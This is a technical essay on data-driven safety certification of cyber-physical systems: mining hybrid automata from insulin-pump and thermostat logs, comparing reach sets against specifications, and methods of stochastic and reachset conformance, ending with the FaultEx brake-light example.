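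The ratio p/p′ can become very large if a pattern is common in the first window and almost absent from the second. N-HyMn therefore uses RuLSIF, which caps the ratio at 1/α by replacing p′ with the mixture αp + (1 − α)p′, for some α between 0 and 1. RuLSIF estimates this ratio without first estimating either distribution. Each peak in the score marks a possible mode change. Lamrani set the window to 20 minutes for the pump because its insulin starts to act 10 minutes after delivery and peaks at 30 minutes, so choosing the window takes some prior knowledge of the system.

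N-HyMn then groups similar switches with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points and treats isolated points as noise. In the pump trial, a cluster needed at least 10 examples of a switch. Discarding the noise removes false alarms, but it can also remove rare modes. In Lamrani's example, an outside influence, such as the open window described earlier, disturbs a thermostat while the heater is on. If this happens often, the algorithm blends the disturbance into the equation for ON, while a few occurrences leave the equation unchanged. Either way, the learned automaton has no separate mode for the open window.

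For each type of switch, N-HyMn relates the controller's new output to every subset of the candidate predictors (255 subsets for eight predictors). It keeps the subset with the lowest cross-validation error, which it calculates by leaving out each data point in turn, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing point. For the guards, it uses the readings one and two steps before each switch, because the condition should hold at the later reading but not at the earlier one. For the equations of motion, it fits polynomials, which can include products such as glucose × insulin. *Operational Data-Driven Feedback for Safety Evaluation of Agent-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) gives the running time as O(kn²), where k is the number of samples and n the number of variables, so a log twice as long takes about twice as long to process.

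In their 2020 paper, Lamrani and colleagues tried an early non-linear version. Their clinical data were glucose readings and meals from the Mayo Clinic, and a simulator supplied the insulin concentrations for one patient. The algorithm found 12 segments, reduced them to the same three modes and recovered the same control law. Its equation for the rate of change of plasma insulin is −0.23I − 0.09G + 17.03, where I is plasma insulin and G is glucose. Neither this equation nor the reference equation they started from includes the pump's insulin rate, so the learned equation cannot, on its own, predict how the patient's insulin level would respond to a different dose from the pump.

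### The 670G trial without a reference model

Lamrani obtained records through the Mayo Clinic from 60 people with type 1 diabetes who used the MiniMed 670G insulin pump over three months. The records contained glucose readings, the carbohydrates patients entered for meals, and the pump's rates of basal insulin (the background supply) and bolus insulin (a larger dose for a meal or a high reading). One analysis used no reference model, as a certifier might have to if the manufacturer refused to supply one.

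Lamrani chose eight predictors for the insulin rate: the current and previous glucose readings, the slope of glucose, the carbohydrates and the four previous doses. With no specification to fix the number of modes, N-HyMn built six automata with between two and seven modes. It learned them from seven days of data, and nine more days were available for testing. All six automata met the 2% error limit that Lamrani set, but Lamrani did not say what it was a percentage of.

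The automaton with two modes matched the records most closely. In one mode, the pump delivers only basal insulin. When the patient enters a meal, the pump switches to the other mode and adds a bolus that depends on the carbohydrates. Over five test days, the RMSE averaged about 0.000078 units of insulin per hour and hardly varied. This is less than 0.01% of a basal rate of 1 unit per hour.

This small error may overstate how closely N-HyMn copied the pump's program, because half of the predictors are recent doses. Basal insulin often changes slowly, so a model that repeated the last dose could do quite well without learning how the pump responds to glucose. In the mined formula for the basal mode, the largest weight on any past dose is 0.9, for the dose three steps earlier.

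Past doses belong in the model because the 670G's controller estimates how much earlier insulin is still in the body and reduces the next dose accordingly. To find out how much N-HyMn had learned beyond this dependence on past doses, a certifier could compare its error with that of a model that repeats the last dose. A harder test would feed the automaton the doses it predicted earlier instead of the recorded ones, so that its errors accumulated. Lamrani reports no comparison with a simpler model and does not say whether the test used recorded or predicted doses.

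The low error also suggests that the pump never suspended delivery on the test days, or that the comparison left out the periods when it did. The two-mode automaton has no mode for the 670G's shut-off at predicted low glucose. If the pump had stopped for just one five-minute reading in a day while the automaton predicted 1 unit per hour, that day's RMSE would have been at least 0.059, more than 700 times the reported average. The best-fitting automaton therefore omits the shut-off, which is the part of the pump that most needs checking because it relies on the learned glucose predictor.

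*Operational Data-Driven Feedback for Safety Evaluation of Agent-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* claims that N-HyMn correctly inferred the 670G's specifications. The two-mode automaton alone does not support this claim, which also relies on a second analysis that used the pump's certified description.

### Several models for the same records

All six automata met the error limit, so meeting it did not show how many modes the pump has. This is an identifiability problem, meaning that the data allow more than one model.

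The coefficients raise the same problem. The mined formula for basal insulin includes 8.24 times the current glucose reading, −8.09 times the previous one and −41.39 times the slope. If the slope is the difference between the two readings divided by five minutes, these terms almost cancel, leaving −0.04 times the current reading plus 0.19 times the previous one. Countless other combinations of coefficients would then give exactly the same doses, so a certifier could not treat 8.24 as the pump's real sensitivity to glucose. This does not affect checks of the pump's behaviour as long as the formulas agree in every situation, but automata with two and seven modes might agree only on the days in the log.

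Feedback between the pump and the patient adds another ambiguity. In the braking mode of the simulated pancreas, the insulin rate is always 0.5G + 44.75, where G is glucose. An equation for plasma insulin therefore fits the data from this mode equally well whether it uses the pump's rate or that expression. These data alone cannot show whether the patient's insulin depends on the pump or directly on glucose. Data from the other modes can help, because the dose depends on glucose differently there. Deliberately varying the doses would settle the question faster, but a certifier cannot experiment freely on patients.

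Mined guards depend on which events are in the log. According to the documents that Lamrani used, the 670G gives a food bolus for any meal entry above zero. But the mined threshold is 0.33 in the two-mode automaton and 2.66 in the four-mode automaton, where 2.66 is the smallest meal entry among the listed switches.

Data missing from the log causes other problems. Lamrani took the missing insulin levels from the UVA/Padova simulator, a widely used computer model of type 1 diabetes. The simulator contains the same glucose equations that N-HyMn then had to learn, so recovering them tests the algorithm but provides no evidence about a real patient. Even with these insulin levels, the learned model underestimated glucose for the first 420 minutes because it omitted the body's own response to low glucose.

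HyMn and the 2020 version also assume that the traces contain no noise. Lamrani and colleagues argue that most controllers filter their sensor data, and that a certifier could apply the same filters if the manufacturer documents them. Without filtering, noise can make the slopes these methods depend on too inaccurate to use. If glucose readings are typically off by 5 mg/dL in either direction, the slope between two readings five minutes apart will typically be off by about 1.4 mg/dL a minute, which is often at least as large as the true slope.

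No algorithm can recover a mode that never occurs in the data. If the learned automaton has fewer modes than the specification, Lamrani and colleagues would ask the manufacturer for more traces. This works only for modes that the specification lists, because nobody would know to ask about an undeclared one. Lamrani and colleagues suggest that their method could model MCAS with one mode for on and one for off. But the pump trial required 10 examples of each switch between modes, and MCAS rarely activated in normal flight, so normal flight data may contain too few examples.

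### Later methods and field data

Researchers have since made progress on several of these problems, mostly one at a time. In *A Framework for Identification and Validation of Affine Hybrid Automata*, Yang, Beg and colleagues also learn automata from inputs and outputs. They too find that the interaction between continuous motion and discrete switches is part of the difficulty, especially in industrial systems.

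One way to observe missing modes is to choose the system's inputs instead of waiting for them to occur. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) introduces MELA, which runs a system under a wide range of conditions and records the results. It then sorts the numerical readings into a few intervals, such as low, normal and high, and learns a state machine that engineers can read. These intervals can hide small changes. For example, if "normal" covered 70 to 180, the state machine could not show that a guard had moved from 120 to 130. MELA also requires a system that can be run on demand, so it suits a certifier with a pump on a test bench better than one who has only patients' logs.

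*EMILY* (Banerjee and Gupta, 2024) presents a method for recovering equations when the data omit some of the variables. It reports accurate coefficients on four example systems where an established method, SINDY-MPC, failed to recover them. *Recovering implicit physics model under real-world constraints* (Banerjee and Gupta, 2024) argues that most earlier methods need either simulated data with unrealistically frequent readings or measurements of every variable. Those methods also need the exact times of outside events. Pump logs rarely meet these conditions, since readings come every five minutes and patients may enter meals late. Banerjee and Gupta use a neural network to try different time shifts for the events and keep the shift that best reproduces the readings. They tested this method on four systems, but only one test used real-world data.

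Glucose research since 2025 shows how much results depend on the data. *Integrating Biological-Informed Recurrent Neural Networks for Glucose-Insulin Dynamics Modeling* (2025) combines a neural network with physiological equations and reports a closer fit to glucose levels than a linear model's. Its data came from the UVA/Padova simulator, with a reading every minute. For realism, the simulation included insulin doses given 5 to 30 minutes late and errors in meal estimates.

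Another approach is to report how uncertain each parameter is. *Evidential Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Scientific Discovery* (2025) estimates each parameter of the Bergman model along with a distribution of its plausible values. A wide distribution would show a certifier that the data barely constrain that parameter. However, the method used glucose tolerance tests, in which clinicians measure both glucose and insulin over a few hours. Of these two measurements, a pump's log contains only glucose.

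*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) tests its method on virtual patients and likewise adds insulin measurements, one every 15 minutes for up to six hours. It states that these are an addition to the simulator and not a normal sensor, so a method that does well on this test may still fail on a pump's log.

Real patients are harder to predict. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) used clinical records from people who inject insulin several times a day. Its model learned from each person's first two days of data and began recommending doses on the third. For people with type 2 diabetes, its glucose predictions were wrong by 28.4 mg/dL on average (95% confidence interval 26.8 to 29.9), almost half the distance between the simulated pancreas's guards at 120 and 180. The comparison with N-HyMn's tiny error is loose, because N-HyMn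 predicted the pump's doses, not a patient's glucose. Still, it suggests that a certifier should trust a mined control law more than a mined model of the patient, because the pump runs a fixed program for long stretches while eating, sleep and exercise keep changing the patient's glucose.

The most recent work by Banerjee and Gupta's group presents MERINDA, which recovers equations on a small programmable chip instead of a graphics processor (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025, *Enabling Physical AI at the Edge*). According to results quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, MERINDA used 434 joules of energy instead of 49,375 and 214 megabytes of memory instead of 6,118 on four benchmark systems, while matching the accuracy of the best existing methods. A companion paper, *Model Recovery at the Edge Under Resource Constraints for Physical AI*, reports that MERINDA ran 2.2 times faster than mobile graphics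 processors and used about an eleventh of the working memory.

If a pump could learn the model itself from its recorded data, it could send the certifier a short list of coefficients instead of months of a patient's records. This would protect the patient's privacy more than the manufacturer's secrets, because the coefficients would include the control law.

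## Deciding whether the learned model conforms to the specification

Model mining produces a second automaton, which the certifier compares with the specification model. A line-by-line comparison would raise false alarms, because automata with different coefficients, or even different numbers of modes, can fit the same records equally well. Lamrani and colleagues therefore compare the behaviours the two models can produce. If these match, the safety conclusion behind the certificate still holds. If they differ, the certifier checks whether the learned model's reach set enters the unsafe set.

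### Computing a reach set

Reachability analysis follows a whole range of starting states at once, while a simulation follows only one. Suppose the specified thermostat starts in OFF at some temperature between 74 and 76. After 0.01 units of time, the range has fallen to between 73.3 and 75.2. To cover every moment in between, the software records everything from 73.3 to 76 before taking the next step. Once part of the range reaches 70, that part satisfies the guard and switches to ON, and the software tracks it with the equation for ON while the rest keeps cooling. The calculation ends when a step adds no new states or when it reaches a time limit.

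This is easy with one variable because the ends of the range stay its ends. With several variables, the states form a region that changes shape at every step, and tools usually have to enclose it in a simpler shape. A common choice is the zonotope, the set of all points

c + Gλ, with every entry of λ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and each column of G is a direction in which the set extends. A linear equation of motion turns one zonotope into another, so the software only has to update c and G. The insulin pump's patient model is harder because it multiplies glucose by insulin. The tool can replace that product with a linear approximation, but it then has to enlarge the set by a bound on the error.

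Repeated enclosure can enlarge the set quickly. If a step rotates a square by 45 degrees and the tool draws an upright box around the result, the area doubles, and it doubles again if the next step does the same. Zonotopes avoid this particular growth, but guards reintroduce some of it because the part of a zonotope beyond a guard is usually not a zonotope and needs a new enclosure.

### The four outcomes

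Lamrani and colleagues assume that the manufacturer has already proved the specification model safe, so its reach set does not touch the unsafe set. They then distinguish four cases:

| Case | Learned reach set | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contains the specified reach set and avoids the unsafe set | Safe |
| 2 | Is smaller than the specified set or only partly overlaps it, and avoids the unsafe set | Uncertain: collect more data |
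| 3 | Enters the unsafe set by less than the mining error | Undecided |
| 4 | Enters the unsafe set by more than the mining error | Unsafe |

According to the 2020 paper, case 2 may occur because the system has changed or because the mining went wrong. Lamrani's thesis instead treats the learned model as incomplete and calls for more traces.

The thermostat can produce all four. This time, the unsafe set begins at 83 and the mining error is 0.5. The specified range is still 70 to 80. Suppose the deployed heater responds 0.05 time units after the temperature crosses a guard. During that delay, the temperature keeps moving towards the level it would eventually reach in its current mode, which is 0 in OFF and 100 in ON. The gap between the temperature and that level is multiplied by e^(−0.05), or about 0.951.

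| Deployed thermostat | Lowest temperature | Highest temperature | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches 0.05 late | 70e^(−0.05) = 66.6 | 100 − 20e^(−0.05) = 81.0 | 1 |
| Also has a heating term of 150 instead of 100 | 70e^(−0.05) = 66.6 | 150 − 70e^(−0.05) = 83.4 | 3 |
| Has the heating term of 150 and switches 0.1 late | 70e^(−0.1) = 63.3 | 150 − 70e^(−0.1) = 86.7 | 4 |
| Switches 0.05 late, but its log never rises above 78 | 66.6 | 78.0 | 2 |

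With the stronger heater, the range ends 0.4 inside the unsafe set, which is less than the mining error, so the certifier cannot tell whether the device or the mining is at fault. With the longer delay, the range ends 3.7 inside, which is too far to be due to mining error. The last row could come from a week when the owner had turned the upper setting down. In that case, the learned range covers only part of the specified range, and the certifier needs records from a warmer week.

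For the artificial pancreas, Lamrani and colleagues used a tool called C2E2 to compare reach sets. The sets overlapped completely in some places and almost completely in others. Read strictly, their rule puts an incomplete overlap in case 2, but they applied a tolerance that the rule does not state and judged the difference too small to need an investigation.

### Problems with the rule

R(D), R(L) and R(S) are the reach sets of the deployed system, the learned model and the specification. The rule returns a verdict of "safe" if R(L) contains R(S) and does not touch the unsafe set. But this verdict is guaranteed to hold for the deployed system only if R(L) also contains R(D), meaning that the learned model covers everything the real system can do. The rule never checks this. Finding that R(L) contains R(S) suggests only that the model covers at least the specified range, so the real system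 could still leave both sets through a mode that never appeared in the log.

Lamrani and colleagues judge the learned model by its root mean square error on traces held back from training, and they leave formal guarantees to future work. This average can hide a dangerous exception. Suppose a test log has 10,000 temperature readings, and the learned model predicts all of them exactly except ten, where the real temperature is 5 degrees higher. The error is √(10 × 25 / 10,000), or about 0.16, which is below the 0.5 in the example. Yet if the model predicts a peak of 81 at those ten readings, the room was actually at 86. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) note in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that models fitted in this way describe a system well on average but do not bound how far it can deviate from the model.

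The rule also doesn't test conformance in the usual sense. A device that conforms does only what its specification allows, so R(D) should lie inside R(S), allowing for the tolerance. Case 1 instead requires the learned set to be at least as large as the specified one. The late thermostat falls to 66.6, below its specified minimum of 70, yet the rule classifies it as safe. That may be right about safety, but with a tolerance of 1 degree the device does not conform. Conversely, a better controller that kept the room between 72 and 78 would stay in case 2 however much data the certifier collected, because its range would never contain the specified one.

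The rule can disregard an overlap with the unsafe set because of mining error, but it requires no margin for that error before a "safe" result. With an error of 0.5, the real maximum could be 83.3 when the learned maximum is 82.8, and the result would still be "safe". A cautious certifier would require the learned range to stop at 82.5. It is also unclear how to measure the error. In the thermostat, the prediction and the unsafe set are both temperatures. In the 670G trial, Lamrani measured the error in units of insulin per hour, but the unsafe sets are glucose levels, and neither the thesis nor the paper converts one into the other.

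A verdict of "unsafe" can also be wrong, because the overlap may exist only in the enlarged reach set the tool computes. This problem does not arise for the thermostat, because its range is exact and anyone can simulate the run that reaches 86.7. For an insulin pump, the certifier should look for an unsafe run in the learned model and then try to reproduce it on a test bench before alleging a violation.

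Missing data can also produce a false alarm. Suppose the log stops at 78 degrees with the heater still on and contains no earlier switch from ON to OFF. The mining algorithm then cannot learn the upper guard. An automaton without that guard would keep heating towards 100, and the rule would classify a working thermostat as non-conforming. Counting modes would not reveal the gap, because both ON and OFF are present.

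A system's behavior can change even when the reach sets match exactly. If both of the thermostat's rates double, to dx/dt = −2x in OFF and −2x + 200 in ON, the temperature still moves between 70 and 80. But a full cycle takes 0.27 units of time instead of 0.54, so the heater switches twice as often and may wear out sooner. Reach sets also don't show how often a state is reached. A pump that lets glucose fall to 65 once a year has the same reach set as one that does so every night, provided the rest of their ranges match.

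### Stricter definitions of conformance

Some of these gaps arise because the comparison combines all times into one large set. Other definitions keep more of the timing or add probabilities. In the table, D is the deployed system and M is the model that is supposed to cover it. Y₁ and Y₂ are the outputs of any two systems being compared, and y₁ and y₂ are single traces from them.

| Definition | Formula | What it guarantees | What the certifier needs |
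|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Yₖ(D) ⊆ Yₖ(M) at every time step k | The system cannot produce an output at step k that the model cannot reach then | The model, starting states, inputs and measured outputs |
| Trace conformance | Traces(D, u) ⊆ Traces(M, u) for every input u | Requirements on the order and timing of outputs carry over | The same, with unbroken traces |
| Simulation conformance | The same inclusion for joint traces of states and outputs | Requirements on internal states carry over too | The same, plus measurements of every state |
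| Closeness in time and value | For each t there is an s, at most τ away, at which y₂(s) is within ε of y₁(t), and vice versa | Requirements carry over after the certifier loosens them by τ and ε | Pairs of traces for the same inputs |
| Stochastic conformance | P(d(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ | With probability at least 1 − δ, the outputs stay within ε, so requirements met with enough margin carry over | Many paired runs and a distance d |
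| Probabilistic conformance | P(Y₁ meets φ) and P(Y₂ meets φ) differ by at most c | The chance of meeting requirement φ is nearly the same | Many runs of each system, and φ |

The inclusions protect the certifier only if they hold for all the system's behaviour, but finite records can show only that the model covers the recorded traces.

Reachset conformance keeps a separate set for each time step, so it can detect the thermostat with doubled rates. If both thermostats start in OFF at 75, the specified one is at 72.8 after 0.03 units of time and the fast one is at 70.6. However, reachset conformance doesn't check how the states at different steps are connected. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff illustrate this with a hanging pendulum that receives one small push, to the left or to the right. In their simplified version, the pendulum has the same position at the first two steps, either a or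 −a. A device that jumped from a to −a would be within the reach set at both steps, although the model doesn't allow that jump.

Trace conformance rules out that jump because the model has to reproduce the whole sequence. It therefore preserves requirements written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "after a low reading, insulin stops until glucose recovers". Simulation conformance extends this to hidden states, so for an insulin pump the certifier would have to rely on simulated values for the patient's plasma insulin.

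*Report on modelling of networked cyber-physical system for verification and control* (Stursberg, Kontny and colleagues, 2017) shows how to prove trace conformance between two models. In its small example, the detailed model follows dx/dt = −x, and the simpler one allows any rate within 0.01 of −0.99x. Since x stays between −1 and 1, −x and −0.99x differ by at most 0.01, so every trace of the detailed model is also a trace of the simpler one, provided the simpler model allows the same starting values.

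For larger models, a monitor runs alongside the detailed model and enters an error state as soon as the rate leaves the permitted band. A reachability tool called SpaceEx checks whether the monitor can ever reach that state. If it can't, the models conform. If the tool finds that it can, the result is inconclusive, again because the tool's reach sets are too large. In a test on an experimental electric brake from Bosch, the method compared a controller that acts every millisecond with an idealised continuous one. A single check took around 150 seconds on a workstation.

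A certifier could treat the learned automaton as the detailed model and the specification as the simpler one. A successful proof would show that the specification permits everything the learned automaton can do, but not that the automaton captures everything the device can do. The certifier would also need the equations of both the automaton and the specification, including any control law in the specification.

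### Tolerances in time and value

Real systems rarely reproduce a specified trace exactly, even when nothing is wrong. Lamrani's review of earlier work distinguishes distances that compare the timing of two traces, their values, or both, and cites a 2015 thesis by Abbas for the combination. Both matter for the late thermostat, because its cycle takes 0.76 units of time, against 0.54 for the specified one, and the two soon get out of step. When the late thermostat reaches its second low point, at 66.6 degrees, the specified one is already back up to 77.1. Comparing them at the same times therefore gives a difference of 10.5 degrees, although their ranges differ by at most 3.4.

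Allowing a time shift reduces the difference, but it can also make the test too weak. If τ is 0.4, the allowed window covers a full cycle of either thermostat, and away from the ends of the log the certifier can nearly always find a matching temperature within it. The test then passes with ε at about 3.4, but it has compared only the two temperature ranges. With τ at 0.05, the test fails even if ε is 5. Neither τ nor ε is meaningful on its own, so the certifier has to choose both before seeing the log, based on how much delay the application can tolerate.

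### Conformance when behaviour is random

Patients, sensors and traffic vary even when the recorded inputs are the same, so a fixed limit on the difference between outputs may be too strict. In *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) use the stochastic definition in the table, which is based on how often the outputs of two systems stay close. For example, if the specified thermostat never exceeds 80, and the deployed one stays within 2 degrees of it for a whole trace with a probability of at least 95%, then the deployed thermostat stays at or below 82 with at least that probability. A certifier who has already tested the specification thoroughly can apply those results to a changed system with fewer new runs.

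The certifier estimates the limit from data with conformal prediction. This method assumes that the recorded runs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The certifier calculates the largest difference in each paired run. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest of these values will be at least as large as the largest difference in the next run with a probability of at least 95%. The method doesn't assume anything about the shape of the distribution.

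But the remaining 5% of runs can be slightly wrong or disastrous, so Qin and colleagues also propose measures of tail risk. For example, two pumps might each keep glucose within 2 mg/dL of the specified level on 95% of days, but on the other days the first is off by 40 and the second by 100. Both have the same 95% limit, but the second has a higher conditional value at risk, which is the average difference over the worst 5% of days.

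The definition depends heavily on how the certifier pairs the runs. Qin and colleagues consider two identical systems whose outputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and a. If a is 10, two such outputs are within 1 of each other only 19% of the time, so a system could fail a comparison with an exact copy of itself. In a simulation, the certifier can give both systems the same random disturbances. The certifier cannot do this with a patient's log, because a simulator can replay the recorded meals but not unrecorded stress or sleep. Some of the measured difference will therefore come from the patient, and the certifier may attribute it to the pump.

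*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang et al., 2020) avoids pairing by comparing how often each system meets a requirement. It develops a statistical test and applies it to, among other things, a requirement on settling time for two lane-keeping controllers, one conventional and one based on a neural network. For a pump, the requirement might be to keep glucose above 70 all night. If the specification model meets it on 99% of nights and the deployed pump on 90%, the difference is 0.09. The comparison can detect this difference even when the two systems have equal reach sets, and it would work with separate groups of patients if the groups were comparable.

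Qin and colleagues object that two systems can meet a requirement equally often while behaving completely differently. One insulin pump might produce few low glucose readings because it doses well, and another because it gives too little insulin. Checking for high glucose would expose the second pump, but someone has to think of adding that check. This objection is serious for a certifier looking for undeclared behaviour, but I would not call it fatal for one with a complete list of safety requirements.

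### Estimating what the log has missed

Since 2025, research on reachset conformance has addressed the step missing from case 1, generalising from the logged traces to future ones. ConfID, a method by Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, adds uncertainty to an existing model's starting state, inputs and outputs. It uses optimisation to find uncertainty sets just large enough for the model to cover every recorded trace, while keeping its reach sets small. The method works for reachset, trace or simulation conformance.

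The useful result for a certifier is a bound on coverage, the probability that the model will also cover a new trace. If the method fits d uncertainty parameters to n recorded test cases, the expected coverage is at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

If a certifier had one trace from each of the 60 patients in the 670G trial and fitted five parameters, the expected coverage for a new patient would be at least 1 − 5/61, or about 92%. If the certifier had several weeks of data from each patient, they could not count each week as an independent case, because weeks from the same person resemble each other.

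A stronger bound limits the risk of having drawn an unrepresentative set of test cases. With a probability of at least

1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

the coverage is at least 1 − ε, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. For a pendulum with five parameters and 500 traces, this gives at least 95% coverage with a confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 traces. In simulations with between 50 and 200 traces, only 5 of 2,400 trials fell below the bound at 99% confidence, when up to 24 would have been acceptable.

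These figures are much better evidence than a small average error, but they apply to whole traces and hold only if the recorded cases are independent and come from the same conditions as later use. If engineers choose difficult tests, the bound describes coverage in tests of that kind. The bound also applies only to measured quantities, which for a pump would be the glucose sensor's readings and not the patient's actual blood glucose. 95% coverage permits one trace in 20 to fall outside the model. Reducing the expected share to one in a million with five parameters would require about five million traces under the first formula, so the bound provides little evidence about a function as rarely active as MCAS.

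ConfID also requires smooth equations, which a pump that jumps between insulin rates does not have. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff cite earlier work on uncertainty sets for hybrid models, but their own coverage results do not automatically extend to an automaton mined by HyMn or N-HyMn. A certifier could apply those results within a single mode, but many dangerous errors involve the switch between modes.

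### Black-box parts and software updates

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) test reachset-conformant models on a car-brake test bench, varying the temperature and making the disc wet or corroded. A single conventional model fitted to six test cases had a mean squared pressure error of 0.175, while models fitted to each case separately had errors between about 0.011 and 0.023. The researchers then added uncertainty to the model at six places and fitted it to the same six cases. Its reach sets also enclosed two cases left out of the fitting. This is encouraging, but with six cases and at least six parameters, the guaranteed expected coverage is at most 1 − 6/7, or 14%. The researchers say that useful guarantees would need many more tests, with more varied inputs.

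It also modelled the brake's hydraulic unit as a black box, using only records of its inputs and outputs. If each part has a reachset-conformant model, connecting the models the way the parts are connected gives a reachset-conformant model of the whole. A supplier could therefore keep its algorithm secret while the certifier works with records of the unit and a description of its connections. The combined model usually has larger reach sets than one fitted to the whole system, so this secrecy may prevent the manufacturer from getting a clear verdict of "safe".

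After a software update, data from the old version may be less relevant. Lützow and colleagues describe a 2025 method that updates the uncertainty set without the original records. The new set must contain the old one scaled by a factor λ between 0 and 1. If the system has not changed, λ is 1 and the model keeps all its earlier uncertainty. After a major change, λ can be 0, which means starting again. Until enough data from the updated system arrive, engineers can enlarge the old set by a margin they consider cautious and repeat the reachability analysis, but no statistical guarantee supports that margin. A certifier therefore has the weakest guarantee just after an update, when a new fault is most likely to appear.

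## The exchange between manufacturer and certifier

If the certifier can't reach a decision by comparing reach sets, repeating the comparison on the same log rarely helps. The certifier needs new information from the manufacturer, such as another month of traces or a missing detail of the specification, and the manufacturer then has to decide how much to hand over. Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta propose a procedure for this exchange, which they call a certification game.

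### The certification game

Skysong Innovations' *Optimizing Safety Certification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), an invention notice for the procedure, describes an iterative game between the manufacturer and the certifier. The manufacturer tries to find the best set of information to share so that the certifier can assess safety accurately. The certifier tries to make that assessment from the information it receives, using model mining and reachability analysis. The notice gives two reasons for not disclosing the full design: the manufacturer may have trade secrets, and the certifier may not have time to study the internal details.

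In each round, the manufacturer shares traces and some description of the system. The certifier mines an automaton, computes its reach set and compares it with the specification, then accepts the system, rejects it or asks for more information. Lamrani lists three possible causes of a negative result: the documents don't match the behaviour, there are too few traces, or the manufacturer left important information out of the specification. If N-HyMn finds no formula that predicts the controller's output with almost no error, it returns a message that more traces may help, which can also prompt the certifier to request them.

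For an insulin pump, a game might go like this:

| Round | The manufacturer shares | The certifier finds | The certifier's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four weeks of glucose, meal and insulin records | Two modes, neither of which stops insulin at low glucose | Asks for nights when the pump stopped delivery |
| 2 | Twelve such nights | A third mode, but no glucose reading that explains when it starts | Asks what triggers the shut-off |
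| 3 | The pump's logged 30-minute predictions, which trigger it | A guard on predicted glucose, and a reach set outside the unsafe set | Accepts |

By the end, the certifier knows the shut-off threshold but has not seen the weights of the glucose predictor.

The notice doesn't define when the game ends. The four-case rule for comparing reach sets partly answers this, since a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" ends the game and an uncertain one leads to another round. But the verdict can stay uncertain forever, as it would for a controller that keeps a room within a narrower range than specified. A workable game therefore needs a final round and a default result. The manufacturer has a reason to share information if the default is rejection, but to stall if the existing certificate stands. The notice also claims that the game minimises the cost and time of certification, but reports no trial.

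### A pump that stopped matching its description

In this work, Lamrani's second analysis of the MiniMed 670G comes closest to a real exchange. It compared the pump's records with its certified description and ended with a question for the manufacturer.

According to the description, the pump's automatic basal mode combines insulin feedback, which reduces the dose to allow for earlier insulin, with a PID controller. A PID controller adds three terms, each with a multiplier called a gain: the current gap between glucose and its target, the gap accumulated over time and how fast the gap is changing. Lamrani implemented this control structure in the UVA/Padova simulator and used the pump's records to generate values for the variables the pump does not log. N-HyMn then mined an automaton from the combined data.

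The mined model matched the early records but not the rest. Lamrani suspected that the controller periodically retuned itself. Lamrani reports that the FDA's certification documents did not mention such a component, but a patent that the manufacturer obtained in July 2014 did. In the patent, if a preselected condition has been true within a set period, the controller multiplies all three gains by 1 + α at the end of the period. The patent describes versions with different period lengths and different rules for choosing α.

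Lamrani therefore let N-HyMn try values of α from −5 to 15. With the right values, it reproduced the recorded doses exactly for one user over 200 minutes. Lamrani cautions that these results need further investigation.

That caution is justified because the 200 minutes are about 0.15% of one patient's three months of records, and the range of α is very wide. An α of 15 multiplies the gains by 16. An α of −5 multiplies them by −4, so the pump would deliver less insulin as glucose rose.

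Being free to choose α also makes it easy to match the log. Suppose the PID part of the original controller would deliver 0.8 units per hour, but the log shows 1.2. Setting α to 0.5 removes the difference, whatever its real cause. If α can change at each of the 40 readings in 200 minutes, the model can match almost any log. The patented rule is much stricter because it changes the gains only at the end of a period and only if the condition holds. A better test would estimate α in one period and use it to predict the doses in the next.

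A good match could also fail later because small errors build up in the accumulated gap. If the simulated target is wrong by 1 mg/dL, the accumulated gap is wrong by 60 mg/dL-minutes after an hour and by 1,440 after a day. The patent doesn't prove that the product has the feature either, since companies don't put every feature they patent into every product. If the FDA documents were the public ones, a feature missing from them would not show that the manufacturer hid it from the agency, because the FDA leaves trade secrets out of its public summaries.

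The trial shows that the certified description, as Lamrani implemented it, did not explain the records. It does not show why, and it does not support the claim that N-HyMn correctly inferred the 670G's specifications. The certifier does have good reason to ask whether this pump changes its gains, and if so, when and by how much. The manufacturer could answer with the condition for an update and the limits on α. The certifier could then start from the gains it had already mined and compute a reach set that covers every permitted value of α.

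### Tracing a change back to the code

*FaultEx* (Gupta, Banerjee and Lamrani, 2021) offers a way to make the certifier's questions more precise. It mines an automaton from a deployed system's traces and compares it with a state machine extracted from the control code, to try to link a change in behaviour to particular variables and conditions in the program. According to Skysong Innovations' *Safety Assurance of Cyber-Physical System Control Code by Analysis of Input/Output Response* (2022), this comparison can expose the effects of bugs and patches, as well as faults that arise from hardware differences and that a code review could miss.

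*Systems and Methods for Explaining Operational Changes in Terms of Design Variables* (2023), a US patent application for the method, demonstrates it on an emulator of a heavy vehicle's brake lights. All four lights are dim until the driver brakes. If the vehicle is stationary, they all come on. If it is moving, the outer lights come on and the inner ones flash three times over 1.5 seconds before staying on.

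The inventors then introduced a fault by storing speed as a signed number with a maximum of 127. The program read higher speeds as negative, so the lights came on without flashing, as if the vehicle were stationary. (The application calls this number a "signed int", but 127 is the limit of a signed eight-bit number, and an ordinary integer on an Arduino can hold much larger values.)

FaultEx used three minutes of traces, sampled four times a second. It mined them much as HyMn does, but matched each segment to a simple waveform, such as a constant level or a square wave, and found three modes. In the resulting automaton, braking turned all the lights on without flashing when speed was zero or above 140.

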